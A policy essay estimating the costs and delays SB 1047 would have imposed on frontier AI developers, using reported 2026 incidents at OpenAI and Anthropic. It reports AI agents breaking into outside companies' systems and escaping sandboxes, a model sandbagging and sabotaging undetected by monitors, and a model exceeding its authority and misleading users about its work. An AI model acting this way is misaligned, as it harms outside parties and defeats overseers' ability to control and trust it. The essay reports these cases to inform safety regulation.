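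SL5 would also take years to reach. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with AI labs and government partners, starts with the measures that need the most advance planning, such as building facilities and buying hardware. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the research and development would take up to five years. If SB 1047 had required SL5, no developer could lawfully have started a covered training run in January 2025, and the opponents' worst predictions would have been about right.

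A court would probably not have interpreted the duty that way. The bill required reasonable protections, and a developer is hardly careless for lacking protections that nobody has built. It also prescribed no particular security measures, and its definition of an advanced persistent threat covers much more than top-priority operations by leading states. But a developer could hardly rely on ordinary corporate IT security when the bill explicitly mentioned sophisticated attackers. SL3 seems the most plausible minimum for a model trained in 2025, with more expected as models became more dangerous.

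Some labs may not have reached that minimum. The forum summary puts most of them at SL2 or SL3, but this is a second-hand judgement, and labs have good reasons to keep their security details secret. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker working on SL5 said the leading labs were not protected against an attack that a state treats as a priority. The speaker also pointed out that an engineer had left Google, which has a strong reputation for security, with more than 500 documents about chip design.

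The labs' plans for future models were not reassuring either. According to IFP, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI made no commitment to concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. IFP's claims deserve some scepticism, because the essay's author also worked on the RAND report and is arguing for a large government programme. But if a lab did intend to stop at SL2, the security duty would have cost it a significant amount, because SL2 does not protect against syndicates or insiders.

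The added cost is smaller than the total security budget, since any company would protect a model that cost $500 million to train. IFP agrees that companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, but argues that they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and that a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not. The bill would have made companies pay for the difference between the security that suited their business and the security a court thought reasonable.

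Some of that cost would have been lost computing time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that the monitoring tools companies use for ordinary IT may not cope with the volume of data in an AI cluster, and that stopping work to contain an intrusion wastes expensive computing time. A hypothetical security measure that made the chips 1% slower would add about $5 million to the cost of the established lab's run and $1.2 million to the newcomer's, and would make a 100-day run last about a day longer. This is one of the few ways the bill could have slowed training after it had begun.

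Some useful security measures are cheaper, such as limiting how much data can leave a data centre. This makes a frontier model's weights harder to steal and doesn't slow down the chips that do the training. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes weights as easier to defend than ideas, because the weights fill terabytes of storage while an employee can remember an idea.

Most security work carries over from one model to the next. Before each covered run, the developer would have had to check that its protections still suited the risks, but it would not have had to rebuild them. It would have kept paying its security staff every year.

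### The ability to shut down

The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the covered model's training and shutting down every copy and derivative the developer controlled. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described this as a power to be used "in the face of a critical harm", but the bill let developers set the conditions in their own protocols. Before a shutdown, a developer had to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure, for example at a power company that relied on the model.

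Stopping a training run is fairly easy. Developers already save their progress at intervals and restart after hardware failures, and OpenAI paused some of its training for safety reasons in 2026. Stopping every copy in use is harder, especially for a company that offers many products through several cloud providers. The developer needs an up-to-date list of where the model runs, someone with the authority to turn it off, and preferably a rehearsal. The bill did not define "controlled", so lawyers would have had to decide whether a copy on a cloud partner's servers counted as controlled.

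The shutdown duty had alarmed people who publish their models' weights, because they can't switch off copies that others have downloaded. CalChamber complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into the models themselves. The Assembly committee responded by amending the definition to let developers build the capability into the hardware instead, and to exclude derivatives beyond the developer's control. The final text also excluded unmodified copies beyond the developer's control. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* also describes the duty as limited to copies under the developer's control. The duty therefore would not have required Meta to recall a covered model's weights after publishing them.

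The shutdown duty probably would not have delayed a training run. Engineers could have added the necessary controls while setting up the cluster, and most of the list of copies in use would have mattered only after training. For later models, the main work would have been keeping that list up to date.

### The written protocol

The protocol was the largest writing job in the bill. It had to do nine things:

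- Set out protections and procedures that would meet the duty of reasonable care if the developer followed them.
- State its requirements objectively, in enough detail for the developer or an outsider to readily check whether the developer had followed them.
- Identify a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- Describe how the tests assess the risks of later modifications to the model.
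- Describe how the tests address the possibility that someone uses the model to modify models or create another covered model in a way that leads to critical harm.
- Describe how the developer will fulfil its legal obligations.
- Describe how the developer will implement its safeguards.
- Describe when the developer would carry out a full shutdown.
- Describe how the developer can change the protocol.

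A change in August made this job easier. The June text required developers to identify "specific tests and test results" before training, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, which Anthropic had considered impractical in July. The final bill required only a testing procedure before training and moved the detailed record of tests to the assessment before use or release, so a developer could start training without having designed every test.

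The protocol also had to say that the developer could not train, operate or possess the model, or give outsiders access to it, without following the protocol. Senior staff had to make sure employees and contractors followed it. An established lab probably already has a suitable executive, but that person would probably need help, because the job involves monitoring and reporting as well as signing documents.

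The Attorney General could have requested the full protocol. Developers could have redacted the published copy only as reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, so lawyers and security staff would have had to review it line by line. thezvi considered transparency the main thing SB 1047 added to existing law. Publication would also have saved later developers some work, because they could have borrowed from their competitors' protocols.

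The developer had to review the protocol every year to account for changes in the model's capabilities and in industry best practice. If it changed the protocol materially, it had 30 days to publish the new version. A company with several covered models could probably have reused most of the text, but would have needed to check that the testing procedure suited each new model.

### How the developers' safety frameworks compare

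When Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks, but Meta and xAI had not. Two of the five most likely developers of covered models would therefore have had to write a protocol from scratch. Meta and xAI both published their first frameworks in February 2025, xAI's as a draft. Now that all five labs have some kind of framework, the requirement would mainly be a problem for new developers.

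The frameworks and the protocol overlap most on testing. In 2024 the three published frameworks described dangerous capabilities to test for, such as help with biological weapons, and linked the results to stronger safeguards. They also considered some risks from models that act autonomously, which relates to the risk, addressed in the bill, that a model might help create another dangerous model. A lab with such a framework would have had to rewrite and extend its existing testing plans rather than write new ones.

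The requirement for objective commitments would have left developers with more to do. If OpenAI's framework contained no concrete security measures or benchmarks, as IFP reported, an outsider could not have checked whether OpenAI had met its security commitments. Google DeepMind's promise of SL2 is easier to check, because RAND published benchmarks for each level, but an auditor could still dispute whether a particular system meets them. Developers would have had to replace every vague phrase in their frameworks, such as "appropriate safeguards", with a more precise one that their engineers agreed they could comply with.

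The bill's requirements on derivative models would have been hardest on Meta, which publishes its models' weights. Once the weights are public, a company can't control how others fine-tune the model or withdraw it if something goes wrong, as it could if it had kept them private. Meta's testing procedure would have needed to account for what strangers could do to the model, including removing its safeguards, even though Meta had no duty to shut down their copies.

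The remaining gaps were more legal than technical. A company has no reason to explain in a voluntary framework how it will comply with section 22603 of a California bill. A pledge to pause development also differs from a full shutdown plan, which has to cover copies customers are already using.

Anthropic's own framework shows how much the binding part of the duty might have mattered. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

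SB 1047 would not have prevented this rewrite. If the pledge had been in Anthropic's protocol, Anthropic would have had to follow it while it remained there. But Anthropic could have removed it without the Attorney General's approval, by following its own procedure for changes and publishing the new text within 30 days. The bill did not require a protocol to include a promise to pause training.

The bill would still have set some limits on what a developer could remove from its protocol. The revised protocol had to amount to reasonable care, and a court could consider whether it was inferior to those of developers with comparably powerful models. That comparison might have counted against Anthropic if it had been the only lab to remove such a pledge, but would have offered little protection if its competitors had never made one. The separate ban on using or releasing a model with an unreasonable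 risk would have applied whatever the protocol contained, but a company could have complied with it and kept training.

A binding duty might also have made developers promise less. Breaking a promise in the protocol would have been illegal, rather than just embarrassing like breaking a voluntary pledge, so lawyers would have had a reason to remove ambitious promises before publication. The requirement to be objective would have made it harder for them to use vague language, but they could still have written precise, modest commitments.

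### Costs and delay for the two example developers

The established lab already has a framework and a security team. Suppose that turning the framework into a protocol takes three people four weeks at the low end and eight people ten weeks at the high end. For security, the low estimate is 500 hours to document existing measures. The high estimate is 20 additional engineers for a year, which assumes the lab is at SL2 and needs to reach SL3.

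The newcomer has to write its protocol from scratch, which takes five people 13 weeks on the low estimate and ten people 26 weeks on the high one. This range is plausible because Anthropic's leaders spent months on their first framework. The newcomer also adds two to ten security engineers for a year. Shutdown is the only duty that takes the newcomer less work than the established lab on both estimates, at 100 to 600 hours against 200 to 2,000, because the newcomer has fewer products and copies to track.

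For the senior officer's work, publication and the annual review, the estimates are 200 to 1,500 hours for the established lab and 500 to 2,080 for the newcomer, which might need a full-time officer. At $200 an hour, the added costs for the first year are:

| Duty | Established lab, low | Established lab, high | Newcomer, low | Newcomer, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | $100,000 | $8.3 million | $830,000 | $4.2 million |
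| Shutdown capability | $40,000 | $400,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Writing the protocol | $96,000 | $640,000 | $520,000 | $2.1 million |
| Officer, publication and review | $40,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $420,000 |
| Total | $280,000 | $9.7 million | $1.5 million | $6.8 million |
| Share of the run's computing cost | 0.06% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 5.6% |

These figures leave out security equipment and lost computing, either of which could cost more than the staff. Security makes up most of both high estimates, so the total depends mainly on what security a court would have considered reasonable and how well the company was already protected. A lawyer who expected courts to demand SL4 would have given a much higher figure.

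The effect on timing is easier to estimate. Suppose each company takes 16 weeks to prepare data and arrange computing after deciding on a training run. The established lab can finish its protocol in that time even on the high estimate, so its run isn't delayed. The newcomer needs 13 weeks for its protocol on the low estimate, which causes no delay, and 26 weeks on the high one, which delays its run by ten weeks. If hiring the security engineers and setting up their systems also takes 26 weeks, the delay is still ten weeks, because the newcomer can do both jobs at once.

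Ten weeks is a long time for a start-up to wait, particularly if it has already paid for its chips. But the wait would have come only before its first covered run, and a start-up that knew about the law could have avoided it by starting to write the protocol ten weeks earlier.

### Checks on customers of large computing clusters

A developer that rented its chips would also have faced checks by the company operating the cluster. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to collect the customer's identity, contact details, payment method and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep a record of the internet addresses the customer used to access the cluster.

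Few operators would have had these duties. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip in 2024, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly used for training. A cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to reach the bill's threshold of 10^20. The bill did not specify a precision, and the chip is about twice as fast at lower precision, so 50,000 might have been enough.

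The bill also left unclear which customers the operator had to check. It set no period over which to count a customer's computing, and a company that runs a popular chatbot for long enough could use as much as a training run does. Operators would probably have checked all their largest customers. A lab that trained on its own cluster had no customer to check, but it still needed the shutdown capability required of developers.

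The checks seem unlikely to delay a training run. An operator that rents out $120 million of computing already knows who the customer is and how it will pay, and negotiating a contract of that size takes longer than the paperwork. If the remaining questions take 40 hours of staff time, they cost $8,000, or less than 0.01% of what the newcomer pays for computing. The bill did not require an official to approve the customer before training began.

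The rules might have annoyed repeat customers more. The bill as introduced required operators to confirm a customer's details once a year, but the final version required this before each use of enough computing to train a covered model. A lab that rented the same cluster for several large runs would have faced the checks before each one. The operator could have made the checks part of its normal process for reserving chips, which would have added paperwork but no delay.

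The bill only required the operator to have its own shutdown capability. A cloud company can already disconnect a customer that does not pay, so the technical part of this duty would have been mostly in place. A developer might reasonably worry that the operator would mistakenly shut down an expensive run halfway through, and a careful developer would have written the conditions for a shutdown into the contract.

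## Duties before use or release: testing, safeguards and the ban on unreasonable risk

Before using or releasing a trained covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, record its tests, install safeguards and make the model's actions traceable. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, SB 1047 would have barred the developer from using or releasing the model.

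No state agency had to approve the model. The developer made these judgements itself and could report them to the Attorney General after it started using or releasing the model.

### What counted as use

The final text from the California Legislature applied these duties before any use "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model, or to complying with the law. A lab would therefore have had to finish them before its own staff used the model for other work, even if it never planned to release it. This was a late change. Foley & Lardner noted that the July version restricted only commercial and public use, and that its effect on companies using models in-house was unclear. A later committee analysis by the California State Assembly still describes the risk assessments as work to do "before releasing the models", without mentioning in-house use.

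The exemption covered only the training and evaluation of the covered model itself. A lab could have had a new model grade its own answers during training. On a plain reading, the lab would have had to finish the four jobs before using the model to write training data for a smaller model, write code for the company's products, or look for flaws in an older model, even for safety research.

Pilot use would have caused the most argument. Labs often give an early version to a few employees and watch how they use it for real work. This is a form of evaluation, but it's hard to call it "exclusively" evaluation when the employees are also getting their work done. A lab's lawyers would probably have been comfortable with a pilot designed as a test, with set tasks and close monitoring, but less comfortable with several hundred engineers using the model all day.

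Developers also keep changing a model after its first usable version. The bill required an assessment of the covered model but not of each derivative, so a lab that had assessed an early version could probably have let its staff switch to a lightly modified one without repeating the assessment. The safeguards would still have had to work for the new version. Only further training large enough to create a new covered model would have required a new assessment.

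### The assessment and how long it takes

The developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The bill did not specify any tests or passing scores. Developers had to follow the procedure in their own protocols and consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The bill did not require them to let outsiders test the model before release.

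A developer could have saved time by assuming that its model had a dangerous ability and going straight to safeguards. Showing that a model lacks such an ability is hard, because a weak test may fail to bring it out, and the bill did not forbid developers to use or release a model with such an ability.

OpenAI took roughly this approach in August 2026 with its model GPT-6 Astra. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, calls the highest level of dangerous capability "Critical", a company term distinct from the bill's "critical harm". In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said that evaluations from "the past few days" and expert assessments meant it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level for cyberattacks. It tightened security straight away. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September, 25 days later, that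 the model had reached the level. By then OpenAI had run more automated tests, and in expert-led assessments the model had broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system.

So a few days of testing were enough for a warning, but a firm conclusion took nearly four weeks. Outside testers have had similar periods. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, which it described as relatively short. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its latest models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities had turned up only two months into the work.

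These periods are not exactly comparable. METR had access to a model for three weeks but was not responsible for the whole assessment, and OpenAI also used its 25 days to build safeguards. Still, the periods suggest that a serious assessment in 2025 or 2026 took one to four weeks if the tests already existed, and much longer if the developer had to invent them.

The staff cost of running existing tests is modest. Five people working for 15 days at $200 an hour each would cost $120,000. Computing and outside specialists would cost extra, as would designing good tests, which is probably the largest expense for a newcomer.

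SB 1047 set no minimum testing period. A court would have judged the "quality and rigor" of a developer's evaluation partly by what other labs did, so a week of testing would have looked normal if every lab tested for a week. The bill might therefore have stopped one developer from testing much less than its rivals without doing much to stop all of them from shortening their tests together.

### Did developers test before internal use?

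Until 2026, developers usually published an account of their tests in a system card, which normally appears when the model is released to the public. Readers could learn little from it about what a lab had done before its own staff started using the model. Two models from 2026 provide better evidence.

Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026 and published the system card 42 days later, on 7 April, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page of notes on the card. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a new 24-hour review that Anthropic carried out before it let the model act as an agent more widely inside the company. The review focused on alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

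SB 1047 would have required more than this, because the developer's assessment also had to cover weapons and cyberattacks, including harm that someone else could do with the model's help. A lab would find it hard to do all of that in 24 hours unless it had already tested earlier versions during training. Misuse is less likely when only employees have access, and a court might have accepted lighter safeguards for internal use, but the developer would still have had to make the same assessment.

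OpenAI went further with Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use before Astra became more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these steps that summer, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after it began to suspect that Astra was Critical. So part of what SB 1047 would have required from 2025 was still new at one of the best-prepared labs in August 2026.

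A reasonable argument against testing everything first is that some problems appear only in use. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only after the review, in monitored internal use, and that the long tasks with network access that worried Anthropic were hard to test in advance. Anthropic's system card lists reports from pilot use among its main behavioural evidence. A law that kept the model from staff for longer could have delayed the discovery of these problems.

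I don't think this is a decisive objection to the duty, because developers could have kept running monitored pilots as evaluation, and the bill required only reasonable care. But three extra weeks of tests before internal use might have improved safety less than three weeks of cautious, well-monitored use.

The delay to internal use is also easy to overestimate. Suppose the required tests take 15 working days and a lab already does a one-day review before internal use. If it runs all the tests after training, its staff get the model 14 working days late. If it can do 10 days' worth of the tests on partly trained versions, the delay falls to four working days. The release need not be delayed at all if the lab has six weeks between internal use and release, because it would have done the same work during those weeks.

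### Records and late system cards

The developer had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, but it did not have to publish the record. The bill required the record only "as and when reasonably possible", so a developer could probably have finished writing it up after release.

A system card alone would not have been enough. To repeat a test, an outsider needs to know the model version, the exact questions, the tools the model had, the number of attempts and the scoring method. Labs leave much of this out of system cards, sometimes for good reason, because it is dangerous to publish a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

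Astra's system card shows why such details matter. OpenAI published it on release day, 3 September, and 19 days later corrected the results of a health benchmark because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. The card also warns that the figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. The health benchmark was unrelated to critical harm, but the same mistake in a cyberattack test could have changed the conclusion. Engineers log most of this information anyway, so the added work would have been organising it and keeping old versions of the tests usable.

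Other developers have published their system cards late or not at all. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published its model card (Google's term for a system card) about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. Grok 4 is the most relevant of these because its training used roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, which would almost certainly have made it a covered model.

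These late cards weaken the supporters' claim that developers were already doing what the bill required. A company with finished tests and good records can usually publish a summary within days, so a six-week gap is a reason to ask whether testing was finished on release day. If it wasn't, the testing duty would have delayed that release by however long the remaining work took. But xAI may have had full results in July and been slow to write them up, which SB 1047 would not have punished.

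### Safeguards and traceability

The developer would have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. Common safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, adding separate programs that detect and block misuse, and limiting who can use the riskiest features.

Monitoring can be the expensive part. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models for unauthorised actions takes roughly 20% as much computing as the models themselves use, though this varies a lot between tasks. If a lab spends $50 million on running models with access to tools during training and evaluation, monitoring at that rate costs $10 million, as much as 50,000 staff hours at $200 an hour.

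SB 1047 did not prescribe this kind of monitoring, and in 2025 a careful developer could probably have omitted most of it. Even OpenAI was not yet monitoring all training runs that used tools. Now that OpenAI has adopted the monitoring more widely, a court comparing developers might expect something similar from others with equally capable models. This would add no cost for OpenAI, which pays for the monitoring anyway.

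Safeguards also make the product worse for some users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that they might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A company may lose customers this way even if its release isn't delayed.

The traceability duty was looser. The developer had to take reasonable care, "to the extent reasonably possible", to ensure that people could reliably attribute the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, to the model. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, this mostly means keeping logs that link each action to an account and a model version. OpenAI's experience suggests that this is harder when agents act on the open internet. By October 2026, after a review that began in July,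 it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

A developer that publishes its weights cannot log how others use them. It might have tried watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output, but users can often remove them. Because of the words "reasonably possible", a developer like Meta would probably not have been required to do something impossible.

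### The ban on unreasonable risk

The ban on unreasonable risk could have applied even to a developer that had completed all four tasks. It was the only duty in the bill that could have completely blocked the use or release of a finished model.

The assessment covers what the model is capable of, while the ban on unreasonable risk depends on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A model that could help attack a power grid might be lawful to release if it reliably refuses to do so. As thezvi stressed, developers did not have to prove anything in advance or prevent every harm.

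The bill did not define "unreasonable". A traditional test in American negligence law compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by its size, L. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $4 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million cyberattack from 3% to 1%. It avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million, so the developer should pay for it. If the chance is then 0.1%, the remaining expected loss is $500,000, and cancelling a product worth billions to avoid it would be hard to justify. The answer changes if the harm is a pandemic, because L is then enormous.

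Judges do not apply this formula mechanically, and nobody knows P to within a factor of ten. A court would have considered whether the developer had investigated properly and behaved at least as well as its competitors. The ban would therefore mostly have affected developers that had found a serious danger and wanted to launch anyway, or had deliberately avoided looking for one.

### Would the ban have stopped GPT-6 Astra?

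Astra is the best available test of the ban because OpenAI, its developer, concluded that it was extremely dangerous without safeguards. OpenAI has not published how much computing went into Astra, so the analysis below assumes that it would have been a covered model or a derivative of one.

The assessment would be easy for a model that reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability. Such a model could either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A developer would find it very hard to argue that the model was not "reasonably capable" of materially enabling the kind of cyberattack that the bill counted as critical harm.

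Whether the remaining risk was unreasonable is a harder question. OpenAI decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it had some evidence:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor, refused 59%.
- Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of simulated tests that tempted it to cheat, and Astra never did.
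- OpenAI added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and at first gave advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers.

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. A model that refuses 91.5% of attempts still complies with about one in twelve, although the other safeguards might catch those. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

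OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and sometimes carried out sabotage that the monitors missed.

Outside testers found further problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that Astra is better at staying within its authority. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since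 fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

I think the ban would probably have allowed OpenAI's release. The company had looked hard for the danger, delayed the model while it built safeguards, and kept the most dangerous features from the public. Critical harm is also a high threshold, and a model can misbehave badly without coming near it. If OpenAI had offered the full cyber features to everyone on the first day, the ban might well have applied.

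The bill's main effect on Astra might have come before release, on work inside the company. On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, so staff were already working with the model by then. SB 1047 exempted training and evaluation, but if any of that work was ordinary use, such as writing code, OpenAI would have had to finish the assessment and safeguards first. Its researchers could have lost a few weeks with the model, though the release date might not have changed.

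### The 2026 pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI stopped or delayed work for safety reasons several times in 2026. The table gives the dates and our view of what SB 1047 would have required.

| What OpenAI held back | Dates | Length | Would SB 1047 have required it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some training of its latest models | After the July incident; announced 18 August | Two weeks | Probably not |
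| Its largest planned training run of this kind | Still on hold on 18 August; restarted 28 August | At least 10 days | Probably not |
| Internal work with Astra below the new security standard | From 7 August | Varied by task | Perhaps, for work other than training and evaluation |
| Release of Astra | Warning on 7 August; release on 3 September | Up to 27 days after the warning | Probably, until safeguards were ready |
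| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | After 20 September; training resumed 1 October | About 6 to 11 days | Probably not |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October; shelved by 28 September | No new date | Probably not |

The July and August pauses involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest runs stayed paused. The ban could not have required these pauses, because it did not apply to training. It exempted only "reasonable" evaluation, so a lawyer could have argued that the exemption did not cover a test that lets agents attack real companies. But the ban would still have applied only if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and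 the Hugging Face break-in did far less than $500 million of damage.

The duties before training are a better fit. They included taking reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risk, which could have meant stronger barriers between models and the internet. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". If SB 1047 had led it to do some of this engineering before training started, it would have incurred part of that cost earlier and perhaps avoided part of the pause. But it is just as possible that OpenAI would have considered its old barriers reasonable, as it evidently did until July.

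Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Since OpenAI slowed down without a law, the same requirement in SB 1047 would have added almost no delay.

That depends on OpenAI keeping its rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI described the rewrite as an extension, but a company under commercial pressure could also weaken its rules. The bill's ban on unreasonable risk would then have set a minimum.

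The September pause began after a model in training got limited access to the internet. Mint reported that OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had written that staff should pause the activity if they could not dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that category, the pause came about two hours late. OpenAI would have broken the law by missing the deadline if SB 1047 had been in force and this rule had been part of the company's protocol.

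During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. SB 1047 would probably not have made this pause longer. OpenAI might have needed to update its protocol, but it could have published the new version after training resumed.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI cancelled its release, which had been planned for the following month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it also sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and OpenAI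 would keep refining the underlying model.

Misleading users about its work does not by itself make a model an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The case for applying the ban is stronger if GPT-6.1 had Astra's cyber abilities, since a model that can break into hardened systems and ignores its limits could do a great deal of damage. OpenAI did not cite a risk that serious in its published reasons for shelving the model. It seems to have used a stricter standard than the bill's, in which case SB 1047 would not have changed the release decision. The bill might have mattered for internal use, because a company's staff can still use a shelved model, and the ban covered that use too.

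That summer, on 12 June, the federal government placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, 19 days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had spent the intervening two weeks working with the government (Fortune, 2026). SB 1047 would not have let any California official impose such a restriction without going to court.

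### Costs and delay for the two example developers

On the low estimate, the established lab spends an extra 200 hours on testing, 100 on record-keeping and 100 on traceability, and its existing safeguards are good enough. On the high estimate, it spends an extra 5,000 hours on testing, 1,000 on record-keeping and 2,000 on traceability, and employs ten more engineers for a year to improve its safeguards.

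To design and run its tests, the newcomer needs six people for 13 weeks on the low estimate and 15 people for 26 weeks on the high one. Record-keeping takes 200 to 2,000 hours, and traceability takes 300 to 2,000. For safeguards, the newcomer needs four engineers for half a year on the low estimate and ten for a full year on the high one.

| Duty | Established lab, low | Established lab, high | Newcomer, low | Newcomer, high |
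|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | $40,000 | $1.0 million | $620,000 | $3.1 million |
| Records | $20,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Safeguards | $0 | $4.2 million | $830,000 | $4.2 million |
| Traceability | $20,000 | $400,000 | $60,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | $80,000 | $5.8 million | $1.6 million | $8.1 million |
| Share of the run's computing cost | 0.02% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 6.7% |

Computing for tests and monitoring is an additional cost. If each company spends a tenth of its training budget running models with tools, and has to add monitoring at OpenAI's rate of 20%, the monitoring would cost the newcomer $2.4 million and the established lab $10 million, which is more than the high estimate for all the established lab's staff.

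If testing takes 15 days and review takes one, as in the earlier example, the established lab would start internal use up to 14 working days late. It would probably still release the model on time. The release would slip, by up to 14 working days, only if the lab needed a fixed period of internal use before every launch and could not shorten it.

The newcomer faces a longer wait. On the low estimate, it still needs 15 working days of tests and safeguard work near the end. It does 10 days of that work on partly trained versions, so it is five working days late. On the high estimate, it needs 60 working days, does 20 of them during training, and is 40 working days (eight weeks) late. Both internal use and release are delayed, since the newcomer has nothing to sell or use in the meantime.

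These figures assume that the tests reveal nothing that forces the developer to hold the model back. If there is a 10% chance that they reveal a danger that takes 30 working days to fix, and the developer would have launched anyway without the ban, then the ban adds an average delay of three working days. But that average comes from a six-week delay to one launch in ten and no delay to the rest.

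## The annual third-party audit

From 1 January 2026, SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor each year. Few developers would have done this without a law, so most of the money spent on audits would have been a cost of the bill. The audit would rarely have caused delay, because no training run or release would have had to wait for it.

### What the auditor would have examined

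The audit covered all the developer's duties described so far, as well as its reports to the Attorney General. Under the final text from the California Legislature, the developer had to give the auditor whatever unredacted material the work required. The auditor then had to write a report containing:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply
- any failures to comply, with recommendations for improvement
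- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had the power to enforce it
- the lead auditor's signature

As with the protocol, the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the report and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

The audit would have examined the company's conduct, not tested its models. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped a training run two and a half hours after an alert. To check whether staff broke the company's 30-minute rule, an auditor needs the alert's priority and two timestamps. Finding out whether the model would get around its restrictions again requires testing it, which takes different skills and far more computing.

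*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks.

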